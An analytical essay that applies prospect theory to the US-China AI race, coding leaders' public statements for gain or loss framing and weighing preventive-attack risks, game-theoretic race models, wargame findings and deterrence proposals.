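A rule for classifying leaders as facing gains or losses before examining their choices would help. According to Öztürk, Kai He and Huiyun Feng classify a leader as facing losses when his political legitimacy is challenged. They apply this rule to North Korea's ruler Kim Jong-il, who was ill and arranging his succession when he built nuclear weapons openly instead of in secret. The rule is easier to apply consistently than a judgment about a leader's feelings. But a weak ruler also gains more from looking strong, so the rule does not separate prospect theory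 from explanations based on domestic politics.

Larger studies give mixed results. A sense of loss made American officials more persistent in trade disputes, but it had no significant effect on the outcomes of the 78 conflicts Chung studied. Gallagher (2010), in *Who Ups the Ante?*, argues that scholars have relied too much on leaders' situations and should look at differences in their personalities. She analyzes statistics on when American presidents started and escalated conflicts, and explains those decisions by the presidents' traits. If she is right, two presidents who felt the same loss could choose differently.

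Eisenhower made one of the few real predictions on record during the Suez crisis, more than 20 years before Kahneman and Tversky published their theory. He told his staff that the Soviet leaders, whose policy was failing in Eastern Europe, might be ready for "any wild adventure". Within a day or so he decided they would avoid anything that might lead to war with the United States. The Soviets used their army to crush the uprising in Hungary, where they expected no American resistance, but did not send it to Egypt.

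## Gain and loss in American and Chinese official statements on AI

Historians inferred Carter's and Khrushchev's sense of loss from memoirs and declassified records. Similar records of the AI contest will probably stay closed for decades, so anyone asking how Washington and Beijing see their positions in December 2026 has to rely mostly on public statements. A reader who expects to find loss language will usually find some, and it helps to fix the rules before reading. Three questions are enough to code a passage:

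1. Baseline: what position does the speaker treat as normal or rightful for his own country?
2. Win or keep: would the country acquire something new, or hold on to (or regain) something it already regards as its own?
3. Permanence: does the speaker describe the loss as lasting?

Prospect theory predicts that leaders are most tempted to take risks when they face a sure loss, so a passage counts as a warning sign only if the speaker wants to keep or regain something and also describes the loss as lasting. If a passage does not contain an answer to a question, the entry is "not stated".

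### American texts

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended what Rendall and colleagues quote as "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Acquiring AGI counts as a gain, measured against a baseline in which nobody has it. The Manhattan Project comparison suggests avoiding a loss, since American scientists began the original project partly from fear that Germany would build the bomb first. But the coding depends on what the speaker writes, and the recommendation mentions no loss.

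The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". "Achieve" refers to making a gain and "maintain" to avoiding a loss, so this passage is coded as both. The plan also compares the contest with the space race, which the United States entered from behind and won. It proposes removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and exporting American AI to allies. These proposals aim to speed up American progress, and none involves attacking a rival's programme.

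In his 2026 remarks on AI, Trump treats first place as the baseline. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). Three weeks later he said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period" (IANS, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In September, during a trip to Ireland, he said the United States was ahead and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He then posted the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media.

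The word "win" is ambiguous here, because a country that leads the race can still lose it. "Win, period" implies that the result would be final, but Trump did not explain what the losing country would lose or why it could not catch up later.

His baseline is also more favorable than the evidence supports. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated a similar claim from January half-true, because experts put the lead in models at a few months, though the American advantage in chips was much larger. A president who believes in a large lead would take a sudden Chinese success harder than one who had been told the gap was small.

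When Trump did warn of falling behind, he usually blamed a policy he opposed. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump warns against AI ‘overregulation’, backs one federal US standard* (2025) reports that he objected in November 2025 to separate AI rules in each state. Asianet Newsable quotes a post in which he wrote that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement* quotes him writing the next month that the United States was beating all countries but that this "won't last long" under 50 sets of rules. In July 2026 he claimed that the country would be in last place without his policy of letting companies build their own power plants.

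These passages often refer to loss, but the loss they describe is avoidable. It would follow only if state legislatures or critics of data centres got their way, and changing domestic law would be the remedy. The certainty effect should therefore add little to any temptation to gamble.

### Chinese texts

Xi Jinping has spoken about AI at Politburo study sessions, where experts lecture the Communist Party's top leaders. State media publish summaries of his remarks. In October 2018 he called AI an important means of winning (赢得) the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and that it must "face up to the gap" (正视差距) and redouble its efforts. In both speeches his baseline was a country that was behind in some respects and catching up, and he described nothing that China had held and lost.

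Translation can blur the difference between gaining something and keeping it. In 2025 Xi also told officials to "firmly grasp" (牢牢掌握) the initiative in developing and governing AI, but this does not show that he thinks China already has it. The English phrase could mean holding on to something one already has, but in 2018 he had used the same Chinese words about core AI technologies, in a sentence about making up for China's weaknesses.

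In October 2025 the party published its recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030. They call on officials to consolidate China's strengths, remove bottlenecks, win the strategic initiative amid fierce international competition, and seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications. The wording is most urgent on chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields, where the party wants "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs. This language could come from a government that feels it is losing and is launching a crash programme, or from a rising state with money to spend. The document itself describes the breakthroughs as something to be won.

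China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan, by contrast, presented AI as a public good that all countries should share. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international AI organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement to set it up, according to *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The baseline here is equal access, and Li warned of an exclusion that other countries would suffer along with China.

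Chinese leaders use the language of loss when they talk about foreign restrictions. A common term for a technology that others can cut off is 卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck" and usually translated as "chokepoint". In May 2018, a month after Washington barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, Xi told scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging. In March 2023 he accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Like the official story of the century of humiliation, these complaints blame foreigners for holding the country back. Xi's remedy was self-reliance, which implies that China can recover the loss by its own work.

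| Text | Baseline | Win or keep | Loss called lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Nobody has AGI | Win | Not stated |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Dominance, partly still to be achieved | Both | Not stated |
| Trump, July to September 2026 | First place | Both | Implied |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Behind in some core technologies | Win | No, effort can close the gap |
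| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Equal access | Shared gain | Not stated |
| Party recommendations, October 2025 | Strong in some fields, weak in others | Mostly win | Not stated |
| Xi on containment, March 2023 | Development without obstruction | Regain | No |

No text in the table describes a lasting loss as certain. Trump's texts come closest because they describe both a position to keep and a contest with a permanent outcome, but he presents the United States as winning it.

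### "Sputnik moments" in 2016 and 2025

Commentators have used the phrase "Sputnik moment" for both countries. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and two months later China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the first match had been a sort of Sputnik moment for Chinese politicians and had opened the way to new funding. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor in Chinese technology, popularized the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

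AlphaGo is only loosely comparable to Sputnik. Americans in 1957 thought they were ahead and discovered that they might not be, whereas Chinese officials in 2016 already knew that they trailed. Under the coding rule, AlphaGo therefore counts as revealing a possible gain. The published plan refers to a strategic opportunity and a first-mover advantage, and does not mention a lost position. AlphaGo's influence on Chinese AI policy may also be overstated, because Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI programme only two months after the first match and had probably begun work on it earlier.

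The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 was closer to the original Sputnik moment. R1 was a reasoning model that performed close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost much less to train. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The reference point was American leadership in AI, which R1 threatened. Yet Trump called the release both a wake-up call for American industry and a positive development, since it suggested that companies could get the same results for less money. Because he described the same event as both a loss and a gain on the same day, a single quotation is weak evidence of a leader's reference point.

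People who declare a Sputnik moment usually want something. Andreessen, for example, has campaigned against regulating AI companies, and his firm invests in them. The comparison also leaves out that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles by 1961, four years after Sputnik.

### Distillation, chips and the Shenzhen talks

In three disputes in the autumn of 2026, the two governments described the same events. On 8 September, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. On that view, the proper baseline is the lead the United States would have had without the copying, and the shrinking of that lead is theft.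 Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique, which would make the progress China's own. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department required export licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of illegal diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China have 90 days to get a licence, according to a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a threshold for certain access of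 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by 2026 standards.

American officials described the rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors as closing a gap in existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), called it interference in normal trade and a departure from what the two presidents had agreed, and asked the United States to "return to the right track". Both governments therefore claimed to be defending an established position, but they would probably have done so for legal reasons whatever their leaders felt.

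The Chinese ministry's tone adds little information. In its original Chinese statement, the ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition (强烈不满,坚决反对) to the chip rule (商务部 2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that four weeks earlier the ministry had used nearly the same formula for a much smaller matter, an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. A coder scoring intensity would give both events the same mark, although only the chip rule could slow Chinese developers down. The November statement also threatened countermeasures, but only if Washington persisted.

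Three days after the rule was announced, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

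The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. In 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xinhua reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the White House in September, Xi had claimed a more equal standing, saying that both countries were major AI powers and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other (而不是相互设防) (李 and 颜, 2026, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*). I code this passage as parity, with nothing to win or regain. The wording also suits a government that wants export controls lifted, because withholding chips is a way of guarding against China.

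Trump kept to a baseline of no new limits on AI. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the same day, he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that thinks it is ahead has reason to prefer the status quo.

On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by Chinese state television. The November chip rule therefore uses "American super intelligence technology" to mean ordinary advanced chips and computing. A count of mentions of superintelligence in American documents would show a sudden jump that reflects only this order. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders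 had accepted the new term. In Xinhua's November account, however, Xi still says "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), and only Trump's reported words contain "super intelligence" (超级智能).

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people and companies associated with the United States created most of the race story, by which he meant the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Chinese documents about commanding heights and winning the initiative do not refute this conclusion, because a country can compete hard in factories, chips and applications without trying to be the first to build a superhuman machine. The strongest evidence against it so far comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025, though neither speaks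 for the government.

Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race story believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition overstated foreign dangers. The US Air Force's missile estimates are one example. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also help Meta.

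People with a stake in the AI race do not all want the same policy. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", then wrote that China was "nanoseconds behind", as Quartz reports. Huang wants fewer rules at home and permission to sell chips to China, which most people who warn of a race would oppose. Jacob Helberg, a commission member who championed its Manhattan Project proposal, also had a stake. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI while he was an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US government.

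The plainest descriptions of permanent loss come from outside government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" in which one state has complete control and its rivals' fate depends on its will. It compares the holder of superintelligence with the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running a company that supplied data to AI developers and the military. Their text would be a warning sign on every count in the coding scheme. This is deliberate, because they warn that fear of such a monopoly could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". Officials read such papers, but nobody has shown that any president has adopted the baseline in them.

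Official statements on AI have drawn more commentary than systematic study. In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable development that would transform society, though each promised a different future. Calling the technology inevitable makes staying out look like certain decline, which is close to the sure loss that, in prospect theory, leads people to take risks. In a 2021 article, Jinghan Zeng argued that Beijing talks about AI as a matter of security partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. He traced this to worries about the regime's own security, old anxieties about technological weakness, and rivalry with the United States. Both studies are evidence of how governments talk about AI, but neither measured risk-taking, so they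 provide little evidence of what risks governments would take.

### Audiences and private views

Loss language is weak evidence that a leader feels a loss if leaders who feel none use it almost as often. Suppose 90 percent of leaders who feel they are losing say so in public, and 70 percent of the others say the same because it helps them win a budget or an argument. If an observer initially saw a 50 percent chance that a leader felt a loss, hearing him complain of one should raise that estimate only to 56 percent.

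Trump's post about winning AI had an obvious domestic purpose, with congressional elections seven weeks away. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for slower development, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* that 61 percent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their community, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Trump argued, perhaps sincerely, that China would gain most from a slowdown, which turned a local dispute about buildings and electricity into a question of national defeat.

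Public refusals to regulate AI are no more reliable as evidence of a state's position than public statements of alarm. Before his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials from both countries were already discussing guardrails. The summit produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a researcher who had coded Trump's post as the American position would not have predicted either one.

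More people review Chinese statements before publication. Xinhua's accounts of Xi's meetings are official summaries that give Beijing's version even of the American president's words, so they show the position the party wants readers to see. Study sessions are somewhat better evidence, because Xi is speaking to colleagues whose work he wants to change, and his admission of a gap in April 2025 was unflattering to everyone present. But the admission also supported a call for more effort and money, and state media chose to publish it.

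The two governments' actions can be compared with their statements. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country that thinks the loser of the race loses everything. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China requires developers to register generative AI models with the government and test them extensively before public release, partly with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. Beijing accepts this delay to keep control at home. These policies suggest that neither government has put the race above everything else, although commercial pressure could explain the American policy, and the Chinese tests may take developers little time.

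Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. A president who said that the United States had fallen behind and might not recover would give his opponents an election issue, so he would probably say it only if he believed it or needed support for something drastic. An opposition candidate risks little by saying the same, as Kennedy did when he campaigned on the missile gap.

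## What a state behind in AI could do, and what the theory predicts

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly that it is about to fall permanently behind in AI, but a government could come to believe this about itself in private. It would still have many options besides attack. The table lists eight, roughly in the order leaders would probably fear them.

| Option | What it could restore | What it risks |
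|---|---|---|
| Accept second place | Nothing | Dependence on the rival's goodwill |
| Bargain | A guaranteed share of the benefits, or limits on both sides | The rival breaks the deal once it is stronger |
| Spend more | Part of the gap, perhaps all of it | Wasted money, and a rival that also speeds up |
| Copy the leader's models | Most of the gap, quickly and cheaply | Sanctions, and always staying a step behind |
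| Cut safety work | A few months | An accident, or loss of control over the AI |
| Sabotage by cyberattack | Time, by setting the rival back | Discovery, retaliation and escalation |
| Strike data centres | More time | War with a nuclear-armed state |
| Move against Taiwan | Control of advanced chip factories, or at least their loss to the rival | War with the United States, and no chips for anyone |

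Cutting safety work may belong at the bottom of the table. If a superhuman AI could escape control, the worst result would be at least as bad as nuclear war. But leaders could cut safety work without giving the armed forces any orders, and other countries might not notice.

A cyberattack that destroys six months of a rival's work leaves the attacker no better at building AI. Leaders would count it as a recovery only if they measured their position against the rival's. The same is true of a war over Taiwan that wrecked the island's chip factories. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they expect an AI race to make any crisis there more likely to end in war.

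Copying lets a lagging state recover the most ground with the least danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leader's advantage will not last if spies can steal its models, but that a rival may turn to force if they cannot. Tighter security could therefore push a lagging state towards the options in the lower half of the table.

### Four beliefs behind a dangerous choice

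Prospect theory predicts an unusually dangerous choice only if leaders hold four beliefs at the same time:

1. Decline is almost certain unless they do something drastic.
2. The decline will be permanent.
3. The old position is still the normal one, so anything below it is a loss.
4. At least one option could restore the old position completely.

The next table shows the highest chance of failure at which the declining state's government would attack, with one belief weakened at a time. The state falls to −60 if it does nothing, returns to 0 if its attack succeeds and ends at −100 if the attack fails.

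| What the leaders believe | By expected value | With the 1992 curvature, loss aversion and weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four beliefs | 60% | 76% |
| Decline is only 50 percent likely | 30% | 24% |
| Decline is temporary and costs 20 points, not 60 | 33% | 38% |
| The lower position is now normal | 60% | 31% |
| Success would recover only half of the loss | 43% | 49% |

In the row for temporary decline, the state loses 60 points if an attack fails, because retaliation still accounts for 40. Under prospect theory, weakening any one belief lowers the highest chance of failure that leaders would accept by at least 27 percentage points. A calculating government also becomes more cautious in three of the four cases, so caution in those cases is not evidence for prospect theory. The two explanations differ only when leaders change what they regard as normal. Weakening two beliefs lowers the limit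 further. Leaders who had accepted the decline and expected an attack to recover only half of it would attack only if the chance of failure were below about 16 percent.

The first belief is fragile because it depends on three judgments. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival of the United States would expect American AI to threaten its survival only if it judged that total dominance through AI was technically possible, that the United States was on course to achieve it, and that American leaders would want to use AI in that way. If Chinese leaders thought each of these 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of all three at only 51 percent. They might also expect such dominance to be temporary, which would weaken the second belief.

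The fourth belief may be the hardest to justify, because a strike would usually only buy time. If a successful attack delayed the decline but still left the state at −50, its leaders would accept at most a 14 percent chance of failure under prospect theory, compared with 20 percent if they went by expected value. An attack looks more decisive if the rival has concentrated its project in one place, and Katzke and Futerman note that extreme security measures would probably do this, making the project more vulnerable to a single strike.

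Chinese developers had repeatedly caught up, so neither government had much reason in late 2026 to hold all four beliefs. But leaders could quickly come to hold them if intelligence officers reported that a rival's AI was improving itself at one identifiable complex.

### How likely analysts think an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a list of variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI. Both this paper and a later version from the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

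That second finding concerns the leader rather than the lagging state. It fits prospect theory, which implies that people soon treat gains as their own. A state that had held a monopoly on AGI for a year might see a second AGI as a loss, while a state that had never had AGI would be losing something less definite. But a calculating monopolist might attack too, because AGI could let it win easily. The finding therefore suggests which state might be dangerous but doesn't show why. It also rests on the judgment of two analysts, since no state has yet had such a monopoly.

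Katzke and Futerman rate the danger higher. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant or thought they might win the race themselves.

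The third condition resembles the first belief in the list above. A rival that still hopes to win does not see its loss as certain, so prospect theory also predicts that it will hold back from attacking. Katzke and Futerman object that the race would then have to be dangerously close, leaving nobody time for safety work.

Other analysts want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with espionage and covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The proposal depends on states deciding rationally and understanding the steps of escalation.

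In this form of deterrence, a sense of loss would make the lagging state's threat more believable, because leaders who think they face certain decline are more willing to act. But the leading state would be harder to deter if it also felt it was losing, as an American president might if he thought China had stolen part of his country's lead.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the example of the declining state, this would reduce the loss from coming second to less than 60 points. That should calm a government of either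 type, if its leaders believed the defences would work.

### Games with rational players

Several recent models explain dangerous behaviour in an AI race without any psychology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who care only about their average payoff and must decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and an unsafe system lowers both players' payoffs by 10. The owner of a safe system wins a prize, V, and the other player gets nothing.

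1. Deploying first is worth 0.5V − 6, which is half of the prize minus the cost and half of the catastrophe.
2. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −5, because the catastrophe reaches both players.
3. Deploying first is therefore better than coming second whenever V is above 2.
4. Deploying is worth more than nothing only when V is above 12.

Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. If an unsafe system cost each player 100, the upper limit would rise to 102, but the lower one would stay at 2 because the catastrophe counts equally against leading and following. A Lowy Institute article explains the idea with a product that has a 50 percent chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but a state might if it feared its rival would build it first.

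The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than any payoff in the suicide region. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way, so that the rival accelerates by default. This assumption may fit two companies weeks from a release better than two governments that still have years to talk.

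Loss aversion would slow Tan's race slightly. With the 1992 values, players who measured from their present position would deploy once V passed about 2.7, because they would give more weight to the cost of deploying. The value that players place on coming second matters more. Tan describes second place as a loss of sovereignty but scores it at 0 in the formulas. If leaders scored it below −2, they would deploy even a system that was worth nothing to them, and they would do so even if they maximized expected value.

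Confidence in one's own safety work has a similar effect. If each player thought its own system had a 50 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 40 percent, it would deploy for any prize. Tan suggests making developers liable for damage or promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example, promising about 45 percent would eliminate the suicide region, though a winner with overwhelming power might not keep the promise.

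*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 40, and that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. Speeding up alone then adds 12 points on average. If the shared harm from the risk is below 12 points, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If it is above 12, neither gains by speeding up, as long as each trusts the other to keep to the normal pace.

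If leaders count losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (leaving out curvature and probability weights), this limit depends on which position a country regards as normal. A country that regards second place as normal would see the cost as a loss, so it would show restraint once the cost passed about 8.7. One that regards first place as normal would still show restraint only if the cost passed 12. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations, and it is a serious one, since Washington and Beijing disagree even about why the gap is narrowing.

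Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result for the United States and China. In his simplest game, both countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Allowing for pre-emptive strikes or sudden "wonder weapons" makes the game less stable, while shared dangers such as misaligned AI could make cooperation possible.

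Katzke and Futerman think states would rather not race if they could trust each other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that maximizes its expected payoff should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

Prospect theory can make such trust easier or harder. Leaders who thought of a world without a race as normal would see racing as a certain loss and restraint as their only chance of losing nothing. With the 1992 values, they would hold back if they saw a 2.5 percent chance that the rival would too. Leaders who thought the race had already begun, and measured gains and losses from there, would need to see a chance of about 19 percent. Repeating that a race is under way could therefore make an agreement harder to reach even if nothing else changed.

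### What could hold a lagging state back

Nuclear weapons are the strongest restraint, especially on a government that overweights small chances of catastrophe. But an enemy's AI could weaken this restraint if leaders expected it to find their submarines and missiles, since waiting would then also carry a nuclear danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that states losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, which was built to retaliate even if Soviet leaders were dead. This would protect the threat of retaliation but increase the risk of accident.

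A government might also doubt that sabotage would work. The rival could keep copies of its models elsewhere, rebuild its data centres and rent computing power from companies abroad. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the case for threatened sabotage into three separate claims, which helps show how much has to go right. If an attacker had an 80 percent chance each of noticing the decisive project in time, disabling it and avoiding serious retaliation, the whole plan would have about an even chance of succeeding. A declining state that held all four beliefs would still attack at those odds, so doubts about sabotage would restrain it mainly by making it think that success would only delay the rival.

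Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have no reason to fight over it. Such disbelief now seems less likely to prevent conflict, because Trump and Xi have discussed superintelligence, although Trump also uses the term for ordinary AI.

Uncertainty about who leads can also keep the peace, because a government that might be ahead does not face certain decline. But the same uncertainty can make both sides overconfident. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that a government may misjudge who holds the lead. After AlphaGo's victories, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

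Experts disagree about whether the worst risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers both possibilities. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could improve stability by ending the ambiguity. But clarity would also turn one side's probable defeat into a certain one, which could be dangerous because of the certainty effect.

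### What happens in wargames

Wargames let researchers watch people make these choices, though without real national stakes. In one strategy game, teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system, and that the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as evidence that runners-up "regularly" fight.

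The difference between "sometimes" and "regularly" matters for judging the risk, but neither word gives an actual frequency. The developers' observations also come from people who had agreed to play a game about a dangerous race, and players who expect the game to end soon have little reason to worry about their country's future afterwards. Still, the behaviour matches the prediction that a state facing certain and permanent decline will gamble, because the players know that the winner's AI is decisive under the rules.

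*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a more formal exercise that RAND ran six times. In each run, participants advised an imaginary US president. They first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached what it regarded as AGI and wanted government help.

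Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether any first-mover advantage would last.

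These results suggest that the second belief, that a loss would be permanent, matters. They are weaker evidence of loss aversion, because a calculating adviser who expected a lasting Chinese advantage would also recommend stronger action. The exercise did not compare teams that had always led with teams that had always trailed. Researchers could test the effect of the reference point by giving two groups the same forces and the same forecast, but telling one that its country had just lost the lead and the other that its country had never held it. If the first group took more risks, this would be hard to explain by calculation.

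### Whether to tell leaders what AI could do

The RAND study found that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to have very large effects. If that is right, experts who convince leaders of AI's power may make war more likely. The newsletter Import AI draws on the study to describe a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They could explain to governments how much powerful AI would change the world, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives.

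Suppose experts persuade the declining state's leaders that dominance through AI matters ten times as much as they had thought, so that decline would mean a loss of 600 points and retaliation still a loss of 40. A government that went by expected value would then attack even with a 94 percent chance of failure, compared with 60 percent before. With the 1992 values the limit would be about 99 percent. Even without loss aversion, then, a government would respond in much the same way, so loss aversion is not the source of the dilemma.

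Keeping leaders ignorant has its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues note that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Leaders might then cut safety work without knowing what they were risking. They are also unlikely to stay ignorant, since AI companies advertise their ambitions. Leaders who suddenly learned of a rival's breakthrough would have had no time to get used to it or to prepare safer responses.

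How experts describe the odds may matter more than whether they speak. If the same leaders learned that dominance was worth 600 points but that the rival had only an even chance of achieving it, the highest chance of failure they would accept would fall from 99 percent to about 46 percent. A briefing could honestly describe the rival's success as uncertain, since nobody knows whether lasting dominance is possible. It could also set out the options near the top of the table, such as bargaining and spending more, before leaders have to choose under pressure. Advocates who call defeat certain in order to win money or attention for AI remove the doubt that would otherwise restrain their leaders.
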